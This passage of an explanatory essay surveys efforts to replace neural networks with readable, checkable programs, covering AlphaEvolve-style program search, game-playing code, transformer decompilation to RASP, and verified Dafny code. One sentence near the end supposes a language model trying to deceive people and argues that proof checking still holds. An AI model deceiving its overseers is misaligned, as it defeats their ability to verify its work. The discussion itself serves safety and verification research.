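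AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch needed millions, and it can spend hours testing each candidate. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex entries in 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Strassen's method is valuable because it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they could not be used this way. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

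Google's data centres provide the clearest practical example. When a new job arrives, a scheduler has to choose a machine for it. A poor choice can use up a machine's processors while leaving most of its memory idle, and that memory is then wasted. AlphaEvolve wrote a seven-line function that scores each machine. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

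−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job would use half of each, the score is −3. If it would use 90 per cent of the free processor capacity and 10 per cent of the free memory, the score is about −10, because c/m is 9. So the function avoids lopsided placements, and anyone can work this out with a pencil. After testing it on recent data that the search had not used, Google installed it throughout its data centres, where it recovers 0.7 per cent of computing resources on average.

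Novikov and colleagues chose this function over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They report that the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and install. This is good evidence that companies sometimes prefer readable code for commercial reasons. But the function replaced an earlier formula, and the neural network was only another candidate to replace it. The function's task is also unusually forgiving, because the scheduler rules out unsuitable machines before the function ranks the rest.

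AlphaEvolve's other uses at Google mostly benefited neural networks. A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important operation 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Another change sped up a transformer's attention calculation by 32 per cent. Although these changes are ordinary code, they make deep learning cheaper and so slightly harder to displace.

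The method has since spread beyond Google DeepMind. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to Anant Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

### Programs in place of learned behaviour

Developers normally train a neural network, called a policy, to control a robot or play a game. The policy chooses an action based on the current situation, and training it requires a reward function that scores its behaviour. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model reads the source code of a simulated environment and writes the reward function for it. Eureka is sometimes cited, correctly, as a case of AI writing code that an AI system needs. But people would otherwise have written the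 reward function, and the policy is still a neural network.

Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the building game Minecraft, uses a language model to write skills as small programs and keeps them in a library for later use. Although the saved skills are code, the model has to keep running because it writes new ones as the game continues. In Code as Policies, another early system, a language model writes code that controls a robot. That code handles the robot's decisions, using the output of a separate perception system.

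Complete game-playing programs are a better test, because no network is involved once the game starts. *AutoHarness* compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs for sixteen text games with language models that played the games directly. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning set to high. A few of the games show the pattern:

| Game | Gemini 2.5 Flash playing directly | GPT-5.2 playing directly | Python program by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
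|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 0.325 | 0.429 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.107 | 0.183 | 0.597 |
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.745 | 0.912 |
| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Bandit | 0.398 | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Average of all sixteen | 0.673 | 0.844 | 0.870 |

The programs played much better than the model that wrote them. Their lead over GPT-5.2 is less solid. They won only three games, lost five and tied eight, and their average was higher because they won by large margins. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times, to save money, while the programs played each one twenty times.

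The Minesweeper program's main function is about 200 lines long, and a programmer could follow it in an afternoon. It opens near the middle of the board, works out which squares must be safe from the numbers already showing, and guesses the least risky square when nothing is certain. A programmer reading it would also notice that one of the risk estimates assumes the board has ten mines, which is right for a standard small board and wrong for many others. If a network had the same fault, the only sign would be bad play on larger boards. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) defines an interpretable policy as one whose behaviour a person can understand, explain and predict, and the Minesweeper program seems to meet all three conditions.

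Two-player games are harder, and the best results on them in *AutoHarness* still rely on the language model to choose every move. In a chess competition, 78 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. The researchers had the model write code that rejects such moves, which eliminated them in tests on 145 games. With this code, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of sixteen two-player games. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) instead writes complete policies for games with several players. Each new program joins a shared pool once it wins more than 60 per cent of its games against those already there, so the standard for joining rises as the pool improves.

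*Code to Control* compares its programs on six Atari games with networks trained by PPO, the trial-and-error method mentioned earlier. The programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps of practice. After 20 million steps, PPO won on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, while the programs stayed ahead on the other three. The programs mostly needed fewer than 60,000 steps. The comparison uses the best episodes from each run, which can make lucky runs look better, but the result is still impressive. Two earlier or parallel papers, *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) on Atari and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) on control problems, also report performance competitive with networks.

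The Pong program at first moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. Given a record of the game, the language model rewrote the rule to aim for where the ball would be five ticks later, and halved the distance at which the paddle stopped adjusting. This single revision raised the score from −8 to +18.

But the program works from a list of objects with their positions and speeds, which other software extracts from each frame. That step removes much of the difficulty of an Atari game. The programs for simulated walking robots have a different limit. The language model writes a list of meaningful quantities, such as a joint's speed or a wave that keeps time with the stride, and a numerical search finds a table of weights that turns them into forces on the joints. People can read the list, but the table is the same kind of object as one layer of a neural network.

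### Programs in place of learned predictions

An agent can also plan by trying out actions in a model of its environment, which predicts what will happen after each action. Usually this model is a neural network. In WorldCoder, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a language model writes the environment model as a Python program and corrects the program until its output is right. After that, the Python interpreter runs the simulation without the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that the program's predictions are exactly repeatable and that people can inspect the program and even prove things about it.

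The approach works very well when the rules are simple. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote the rules of Connect Four as code, and a standard planning algorithm used them to choose moves. This program beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1, and all the experiments together cost about $2. Of these results, this one best supports the argument for replacement, because the language model already had everything it needed to play well but could not use it reliably by itself.

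Messier environments are much harder. In the Atari comparison, WorldCoder scored −19 on Pong, while the simple paddle rule scored +18. Small mistakes in a simulation add up over many steps, and planning each action took 46 milliseconds, compared with 11 microseconds for the rule. *Code World Model* (2026) splits the work between code, which tracks what exists in a visual world and how it changes, and a neural network, which turns that information into realistic video. Agents exploring complex open worlds without a set goal have typically learned neural models, according to *One Life to Learn* (2025), which tries to infer readable laws instead. Code has done best at the rule-based parts of these tasks, roughly as the doubts about recognising faces would lead us to expect.

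### Ndea and learning without gradient descent

The projects above use neural networks to find programs. François Chollet wants to replace the learning process as well. He created Keras, a popular deep learning toolkit, and the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, he left Google after ten years and started Ndea, a company, with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. They planned to use deep learning to guide the search for programs.

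By 2026 the ambition had grown to include replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs, according to the notes to an interview on the Y Combinator Startup Podcast. A machine-written summary of the interview by Summify, which is a weak source, calls the learning method "symbolic descent". The method would look for the shortest program that explains the data instead of adjusting millions of weights. Chollet expects it to need far less data and cost less to run. If it worked, it would also remove neural networks from discovery, which the verified-code programme doesn't attempt. It is still a research goal, and the interview includes no benchmark result to compare with deep learning.

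In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger ran a small independent test of how far search gets without neural networks. Their purely symbolic system solves 13.33 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's second version. It takes about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, and people can read all of its reasoning. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. They conclude that a mixture of symbolic and neural systems beats either kind alone, and don't want the field to abandon neural networks.

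*A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Deny, 2026) describes a method that keeps the neural network but replaces backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slopes for gradient descent, with short formulas that each layer uses to adjust its own weights. So far it has worked on small networks and tiny datasets. Even if it scaled up, people could read the learning rules but might not understand what the network had learned.

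### From narrow programs to general replacement

All these successes depend on a scorer that can feasibly be run thousands of times. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate a thousand candidates take 100,000 hours, which a large company can provide for an important problem. They exclude tasks that need experiments by hand. If every score took a month of laboratory work, the same search would be impractical.

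The scorer also has to be accurate, because a search favors programs that the scorer overrates. If a thousand equally good programs are scored with some random error, the highest score will, on average, be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of that error. A team can correct for this by testing the winner on fresh data, as Google did with its scheduler. But fresh data doesn't help if the scorer measures the wrong thing. If the sorting specification lacked its clause about missing numbers, for example, a search would almost immediately find the program that returns an empty list.

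Writing a good scorer can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid answers. An equivalent scorer for a chatbot would have to correctly grade any reply to any question.

The programs are also narrow. *AutoHarness* writes a separate program for each game, while a single language model can play all of them, with varying skill, and do unrelated tasks such as translation. To replace the language model with programs like these, developers would need one for each task and a way to choose the right program for each request, which would probably be a neural network. A collection of narrow programs can also become hard to read as it grows. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus describes a leaked file from Claude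 Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that has 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Marcus, who has long advocated combining neural networks with symbolic code, welcomes the file but calls the code a mess. The code is also built around a language model and doesn't replace it.

**A neural network still does the searching.** If every opaque network were switched off, Google's scheduling function would continue to work, and engineers could adjust its seven lines by hand. The Flappy Bird programs from *Code to Control* come close to this. The three best programs all still worked, unchanged, under stronger gravity and narrower gaps. In the five cases where a program failed, the researchers adjusted only its numbers, without a language model, which fully restored three and improved the other two. Adjusting the numbers did not work when gravity pulled upwards, because that needed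 a new program. So the network is unnecessary for ordinary repairs but still needed for new ideas, unless people are willing to supply them.

This method of proposing and testing doesn't favour readable code, either, and can produce a better neural network if that scores highest. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026) reports that the company Recursive built a coding model called Flint using an automated system, the Eureka Machine (unrelated to Eureka), which proposes research ideas, implements and tests them, and decides what to try next. The system chose a network with 40 billion weights, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. Recursive's chief executive says AI made or improved almost every part of the process, though that is the company's own account.

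Language models can even write code that sets a neural network's weights. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The rules allowed no automatic fitting, and after each attempt the model saw only the network's accuracy and errors. It built filters like the ones researchers designed by hand before deep learning took over. The result falls between an ordinary neural network and a conventional program, because it is a network whose weights are explained by code that people can read.

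Developers can favor readable programs by including readability in the score. AlphaEvolve already allows a separate language model to grade candidates for simplicity. But when a simple program performs worse than a complicated one, a person still has to decide how much performance to give up for simplicity.

### Whether models can write the scorers too

The best reply to these limits is that scorers are programs, so better models should be able to write them. There is already some evidence for this. A language model wrote Eureka's reward functions, which are scorers, and a code model of an environment can score any policy tested in it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes ways to produce test environments in large numbers. AutoWebWorld represents websites as systems with a fixed set of states, so a program can check every step an agent takes. CLI-Gym damages a working computer environment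 with destructive commands, which creates a repair task with a known correct result. If this continues, the months that experts now spend on scorers could shrink to days, and many more narrow jobs would become suitable for program search.

The reply is most convincing when something outside the model can check the scorer. For example, researchers can test a simulation of a machine against recordings of the real one. An exact mathematical rule also works as a scorer, and a proof checker is the most extreme case of a scorer that is reliable and takes little compute to run. A person can often check a scorer even if the programs it judges are too long to read. The cap set scorer only has to count points and look for lines, however strange the function that chose the points.

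Agreement with recorded data isn't always enough, however. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* distinguishes between predicting a game accurately and being adequate for playing it. For example, a code model of Connect Four that misses one kind of diagonal win would predict almost every recorded move correctly, but an agent that planned with it would keep losing the same way. A language model that writes both the program and its scorer could make the same mistake in both, so the score wouldn't reveal it.

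For other jobs, such as translating a poem, the only available judge is a person or another neural network. A language model can often pick the better of two translations, so the search could use it as the scorer, and the finished program would run without it. This would be useful, but the search would optimize for the model's judgments, including the mistaken ones, and people would have to rely on an opaque network to assess whether the readable replacement is any good.

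## Turning trained networks into readable programs

Program search needs a scorer, and for many jobs nobody knows how to write one. But if a trained network already does the job, its weights must contain some method for doing it. Decompilation is the attempt to recover that method as a readable program. Tegmark and Omohundro named this route artificial neuroscience. Researchers judge the program by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour. They have succeeded with many tiny networks that each do one simple task. In general-purpose language models, they have so far replaced only part of one kind of component with programs.

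### Programs that transformers can run

Decompiling a transformer requires a programming language that suits it. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences, which hold one value for each position in the text, such as the token or the position number (0, 1, 2, ...). An element-wise operation changes each value separately, as the ordinary units in a transformer layer do. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together correspond to attention. `select` produces a selector, a table that shows which positions each position takes information from, and `aggregate` uses the selector to average the values at those positions.

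For example, `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` gives each position in a three-token text all the positions whose index is below its number in the list. Position 0 has the number 1, so it gets position 0. Position 1 has the number 0 and gets nothing, and position 2 has the number 2 and gets positions 0 and 1. Aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 over these selections produces 10, 0 and 15, since 15 is the average of 10 and 20.

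Two lines are enough to reverse a text:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the word "hey", position 0 selects position 2, so the output, "yeh", begins with "y". The word's length also has to be computed with the same operations. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that every position can average a sequence that is 1 at the start and 0 everywhere else. In a five-letter word the average is 0.2, and 1/0.2 gives the length, 5.

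Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a standard transformer without any training. It gives each variable its own direction in the lists of numbers that pass through the layers, so the variables don't interfere with one another. Interpretability researchers use these compiled networks to test their tools, because they know in advance which program a tool ought to find. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses one collection of 121 programs that GPT-4 wrote and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers.

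Tracr shows that some set of weights makes a transformer run a given program. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds those weights, because many other sets give the same answers on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention in trained transformers with the attention their programs prescribe. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the resemblance varied between tasks, and the patterns matched only partly for reversing a text.

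The same gap affects attempts to automate decompilation with another neural network. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to translate weights into RASP. Hardly any examples of weights paired with a correct description existed, so they used Tracr to generate them. Their decompiler therefore learned from the tidy weight layouts that a compiler produces, which ordinary training doesn't produce.

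### MIPS and small recurrent networks

An early automatic method for networks that had really been trained came from a group that included Tegmark. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, called it MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It works on recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and keep a memory h that they update at each step:

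hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly. It then rescales and rotates the memory into a standard form, which removes the arbitrary differences between sets of weights that compute the same thing. In a network trained on simple tasks, the memory's values usually fall into a few tight clusters, which MIPS tries to read as bits or whole numbers. For example, a network that adds binary numbers has four clusters, which encode the output digit and the carry, one bit each. If the memory takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2 and the network is storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the memory consists of whole numbers, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each table and writes the result as Python.

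MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks with perfect accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. The comparison is mainly of historical interest, because language models have become far better at programming, and Michaud and colleagues had removed the tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. The more lasting result is that MIPS needed no human-written code to learn from. But it depends on the network storing its memory as bits or integers, and there is no obvious reason why a network that recognises faces would do so.

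### Rewriting a transformer exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for converting small transformers into programs. The transformers resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but have only one to four layers, and each is trained in the standard way on a single task. The method first rewrites the whole network as a program with identical behaviour, then cuts the program down.

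The target language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position's number. In D-RASP, selection is a matter of degree, as it is in real attention. Position i gives an earlier position s the weight

exp(α(i,s)) / Σ exp(α(i,s′))

where α(i,s) is a score computed from the variables at the two positions, and the sum runs over every position up to i.

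One part of a transformer resists exact translation. Before each operation, a step called layer normalisation subtracts the average of the incoming list x and divides by its spread:

(x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β

Suppose x is the sum of a token part and a position part. Without layer norm's division, attention could move the two parts separately and add the results afterwards, so each part could have its own variable in the program. The division prevents this because the position part affects the divisor, which changes how much the token part counts. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant, which gives (x − x̄)γ′ + β, and continue if the network behaves almost exactly as before. They call this the linear layer-norm assumption. They find it plausible partly because Baroni and colleagues adjusted trained language models to work this way with little loss of performance. Huang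 and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds exactly, every GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program with the same outputs, and its weights determine the program directly.

The exact program is usually enormous, because it needs a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate attention operations running side by side. With four heads, a variable can bypass attention or pass through any one of the heads, which makes five versions. Each version can then pass through the ordinary units or bypass them, which makes ten. The two starting variables therefore become 20 after one layer, 200 after two and 2,000 after three. In the fourth layer, every head compares each variable with every other, which takes about 4 million lines per head, or 16 million for all four. These are nearly all of the 16,201,616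 lines in the translation of one four-layer network. By the same formula, the smallest released GPT-2, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

The researchers prune the network in stages and unfold only what remains, so they never write out the full program. Each connection between two parts of the network gets an adjustable gate. Closing the gate replaces the signal with a constant, so the connection can no longer carry information about the input. An automatic procedure adjusts all the gates together, with one penalty for every connection it keeps and another for departing from the network's original outputs. The method is practical because closing one gate removes every route that runs through it. The software then tries to replace the remaining tables of weights with readable operations from a short library, such as "the two tokens are equal" or "one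 position earlier".

Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same output at every position that counts. They treat a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90 per cent, a threshold they say they chose by common sense.

### Sixteen million lines become three

In one task, the network reads a string of letters between a start marker and a separator, and has to output the letter that occurs most often. A one-layer network for this task had an exact translation of 56 lines, and a four-layer network had the translation of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to essentially the same program. In simplified notation, it is:

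```
counts     = aggregate(every position equally, token)
scores     = counts, leaving out the special markers
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

With its two markers, "banana" is eight tokens long. The program's first line calculates each letter's share of the tokens, which is 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n" and 1/8 for "b". The second line uses these shares as scores, which softmax turns into probabilities, so "a" gets the highest probability. A reader can see that the program doesn't depend on the length of the string and can't break a tie. The extracted programs matched their networks on at least 99 per cent of inputs. A network's size is therefore not an obstacle in itself if the method inside it is simple.

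The program extracted from a sorting network is less satisfying. At each step, it gives weight to the numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, with the most weight on the smallest of them, which it writes next. When no larger number remains, it writes the end marker. This method is sensible and a person can understand it, but the program sorts only 90 per cent of test inputs fully correctly. The sorting program described earlier, which inserts numbers one at a time, sorts every list.

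### Which networks can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Correct answers on the longer inputs suggest that a network learned a rule rather than a set of shortcuts. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) had conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If the conjecture is right, the networks that generalise should contain short programs that a decompiler could find.

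Some tasks were algorithmic, such as counting, sorting and copying. The others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, and the network had to identify which symbols could come next.

| | Tasks | Best network generalised | Decompiled, among those | Decompiled, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 of 3 |

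One of the formal languages consists of strings of correctly nested brackets, up to four deep. The extracted program counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It allows an opening bracket only if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket only if at least one is open, and the end of the string only if the counts are equal. A person could check these rules against the definition of the language in a few minutes.

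These results strongly support the idea that some trained transformers run short programs, but they don't show that most do. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried many settings and kept the network that generalised best, so the table covers favourable cases. Five networks that generalised over length could not be decompiled because they relied on the true layer normalisation. The researchers also trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights, and found that generalisation only imperfectly predicted whether a network could be decompiled. In one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. In a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten reached 90 per cent accuracy on the longest inputs, yet two could be decompiled.

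The most worrying result for the replacement argument comes from six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but mostly failed on the longest ones. To test whether these networks had a simple method that only worked on short inputs, Huang and colleagues required the extracted program to match each network only on those inputs. Three networks could then be decompiled, but the other three could not, even though they answered almost all of the short inputs correctly. So a network can be reliable on the inputs people actually use and still have no short program inside it. The researchers regard this as a finding about transformers rather than a failure of their method, but either way it is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the network.

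### How faithful a replacement has to be

A program with a 90 per cent match can differ from the network on one input in ten. Whether this matters depends on what defines the right answer. If people can write a specification, as they can for sorting, the program doesn't need to be faithful to the network. They can read it to learn the method, write a cleaner version, and test or prove that version against the specification, which also removes the network's mistakes. If the network's judgement is the only standard, as it largely is for translation, people can only check how faithful the program is, and a perfectly faithful program would reproduce every mistake the network makes.

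Tests on typical inputs can also miss the loss of rare behaviors, because pruning removes connections that make little difference on the inputs used for pruning. If a network responds harmfully to some rare phrase, the pruned program would probably lack that response. This is good if the program replaces the network, but bad if someone reads the program to find out what the network might do. Pruning would also delete rare but useful abilities, so a replacement could pass its tests and then fail on an unusual case that the network would have handled well.

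### Transformers designed for extraction

Another approach is to change the network before training so that its method will be easy to extract. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer, following earlier work by Friedman and colleagues on Transformer Programs. In an ordinary transformer, every part adds its output to the same list of numbers, so many variables can overlap. The Discrete Transformer instead appends each part's output as a separate variable. Attention can fetch a value from only one position, and each group of ordinary units reads only two variables.

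Gradient descent can't easily choose between discrete options, so training starts with soft choices and gradually hardens them. Each of the two inputs to a group of units may start as a mixture of all the variables, but it narrows to a single variable during training. Software then tests whether each attention head follows a recognisable pattern, such as "copy the previous value" or "copy the largest recent value". For the ordinary units, it searches for a formula that fits their inputs and outputs.

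One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. If x is the current bit and p the previous one, the extracted Python amounts to

v = 3.57 (p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 v + 0.17 x + 0.17 p

Multiplying this out gives roughly 0.99x + 0.99p − 2xp, and the exact rule is x + p − 2xp. If both bits are 1, the program gives about −0.01, which rounds to 0. The raw code is readable only in that its steps are visible. Software also did the further simplification that turned it into a formula people would recognise.

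The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can handle tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. At least one program failed badly, giving the right answer 2 per cent of the time on a task about motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, which makes the benchmark easier.

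The method cannot decompile an existing model, because it requires training a Discrete Transformer from scratch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture gives up some expressive power for interpretability. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer, and the experiments used small models. Using the method to escape lock-in would therefore require a developer to accept a weaker architecture from the start, and nobody has shown how much weaker it would be on language.

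### Python in place of attention patterns

Whole language models are far too large for the methods above, so in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) try to imitate only the attention pattern of each head, the table of weights showing how much every token draws on every earlier one. They studied all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a version of Llama with 3 billion.

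Their method resembles the program search described earlier. They run a model on simple children's stories, record a head's strongest attention weights, and give a summary to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. The language model writes a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a predicted attention table. The researchers then show it the cases where the function did best and worst, and it revises the function once. They put all the functions in a library and choose the best one for each head, even if it was written for a different head. The library cost about $150 to produce, or roughly nine cents per head.

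They score a function by how much its predicted attention pattern overlaps with the real one. The score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if a token puts 0.8 of its attention on the first word and 0.2 on the previous word, a function that puts everything on the first word scores 0.8 / (1.0 + 0.2), or 67 per cent. A crude rule can therefore score quite well if a head puts most of its attention in one place.

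The main text gives average overlaps of 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama, but an appendix gives 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama. Overlap was much lower for BERT, which draws on later words as well as earlier ones. Functions written for a particular head described it poorly, with average overlaps of 46 per cent in GPT-2 and 28 per cent in TinyLlama. In both models, the best function for a head was almost always one written for another head. This suggests that many heads follow a few common patterns, such as attending mainly to the first word, and that the language model was better at describing general patterns than at explaining any given head.

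Overlap doesn't show whether the differences matter, so Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the running models with the functions and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about each next token, and a perplexity of 10 is like choosing between ten equally likely options. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, starting with those that had the highest overlap, average perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent, which would take a perplexity of 10 up to 11.6. The choice of function clearly matters, because functions from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads replaced.

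But the heads with the highest overlap may not be doing much. Hayes and colleagues compared replacing heads with functions to deleting the same heads in the same order. On perplexity, the functions did better than deletion at every level in GPT-2 and Llama, so they capture some of what the heads do. In TinyLlama, they did no better until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On multiple-choice questions, the two approaches were nearly indistinguishable until about half the heads were replaced in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The headline result, that Python can replace 30 to 40 per cent of heads without much harm to question answering, therefore gives too favourable an impression, because deleting the heads does about as little harm in two of the models. Each question set also had only 200 examples, few enough to hide a drop of several percentage points.

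### What remains unexplained

Even a perfect library of attention functions would leave most of a language model in place. If d is the length of the list of numbers that GPT-2 keeps for each token, each layer has about 12d² weights. Computing the attention patterns uses 2d² of them, determining what information the heads copy uses another 2d², and the ordinary units use the remaining 8d². Replacing every attention pattern in GPT-2 with Python code would still leave five-sixths of the weights in its layers necessary. Replacing a quarter of the patterns would remove the need for about 4 per cent.

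Huang and colleagues only partly deal with the ordinary units. Their software found library operations to replace 19 per cent of the unit operations in the extracted programs. Most of the others remain as functions learned in training. To interpret one, the researchers feed in sample inputs and see which outputs it favours. This works well for a function that plainly picks out the largest entry in a list, but a program that still contains a learned function isn't fully readable.

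**Position encodings.** Huang and colleagues' method applies to models that mark position as GPT-2 does, at the start, by adding a learned list of numbers for each position. That is why the exact translation can begin with a separate variable called `pos`. Current language models usually build position into every attention comparison instead, based on how far apart the two tokens are. For these models, one fixed table of weights for each pair of variables would not be enough. This looks like a solvable engineering problem, especially since many of the extracted programs don't use position at all, but Huang and colleagues have not extended the method to such models.

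Each decompiled network learned one task with an exact rule, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else from the same text, with the same weights. Huang and colleagues think a language model as a whole is unlikely to be expressible as a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied. This leaves open how much of a language model could be written as a readable program of any kind.

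Huang and colleagues are more hopeful about finding small programs inside language models, and there is some evidence that these exist. One of their networks learned to copy a list in which no token appears twice. Its program records the token before each position, then looks for the position where the recorded token matches the current one. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, the program finds the position whose previous token was 23 and writes the token there, 6. Other researchers had already found attention heads that do the same thing in real language models, called induction heads. So a readable routine can exist inside a model that is mostly unreadable. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a general language model, and they leave open how many such routines one contains.

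## Proofs and verified code written by AI

A program decompiled from a neural network can match the network on 99 per cent of test inputs and still fail on the next one. If people can write down precisely what a program should do, they can instead demand a machine-checked proof that it does so, and it doesn't matter whether a careful engineer or an unreliable language model wrote the program or the proof.

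This works because a short program, like the Metamath checker described earlier, can check a proof that was very hard to find. It only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, three widely used tools for formal proof, each rely on a small checker of this kind, and the search for proofs happens outside it.

Suppose a language model writes a correct program once in every hundred attempts. A reviewer who catches 95 per cent of the faulty programs would accept about five of them along with the correct one, so most of the accepted programs would be wrong. A sound proof checker would accept none of the faulty ones, because a program that violates its specification has no valid proof. The model's unreliability then wastes computing time but doesn't make the result less safe. This holds even if the model is trying to deceive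 people, since, as Tegmark and Omohundro stress, even a very intelligent system can't prove a falsehood.

People still have to trust the checker, the mathematical description of the machine that runs the program, and the specification, which causes most of the problems.

### One small verified function

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which checks a program against its specification. This Dafny function finds the largest number in a list:

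```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> m >= a[i]
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && m == a[i]
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> m >= a[i]
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && m == a[i]
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
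    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The list must not be empty, the answer m must be at least as large as every number in the list, and m must be one of those numbers. The code keeps the largest number so far and compares it with each new one.

The verifier has to be given the `invariant` lines to complete the proof. They state that m is the largest of the first k numbers, which plays the same role as the "so far" statement in the proof about sorting. When the loop stops, k equals the length of the list, so m is the largest number in the list. The verifier fills in the remaining logic automatically, and the result covers every non-empty list.

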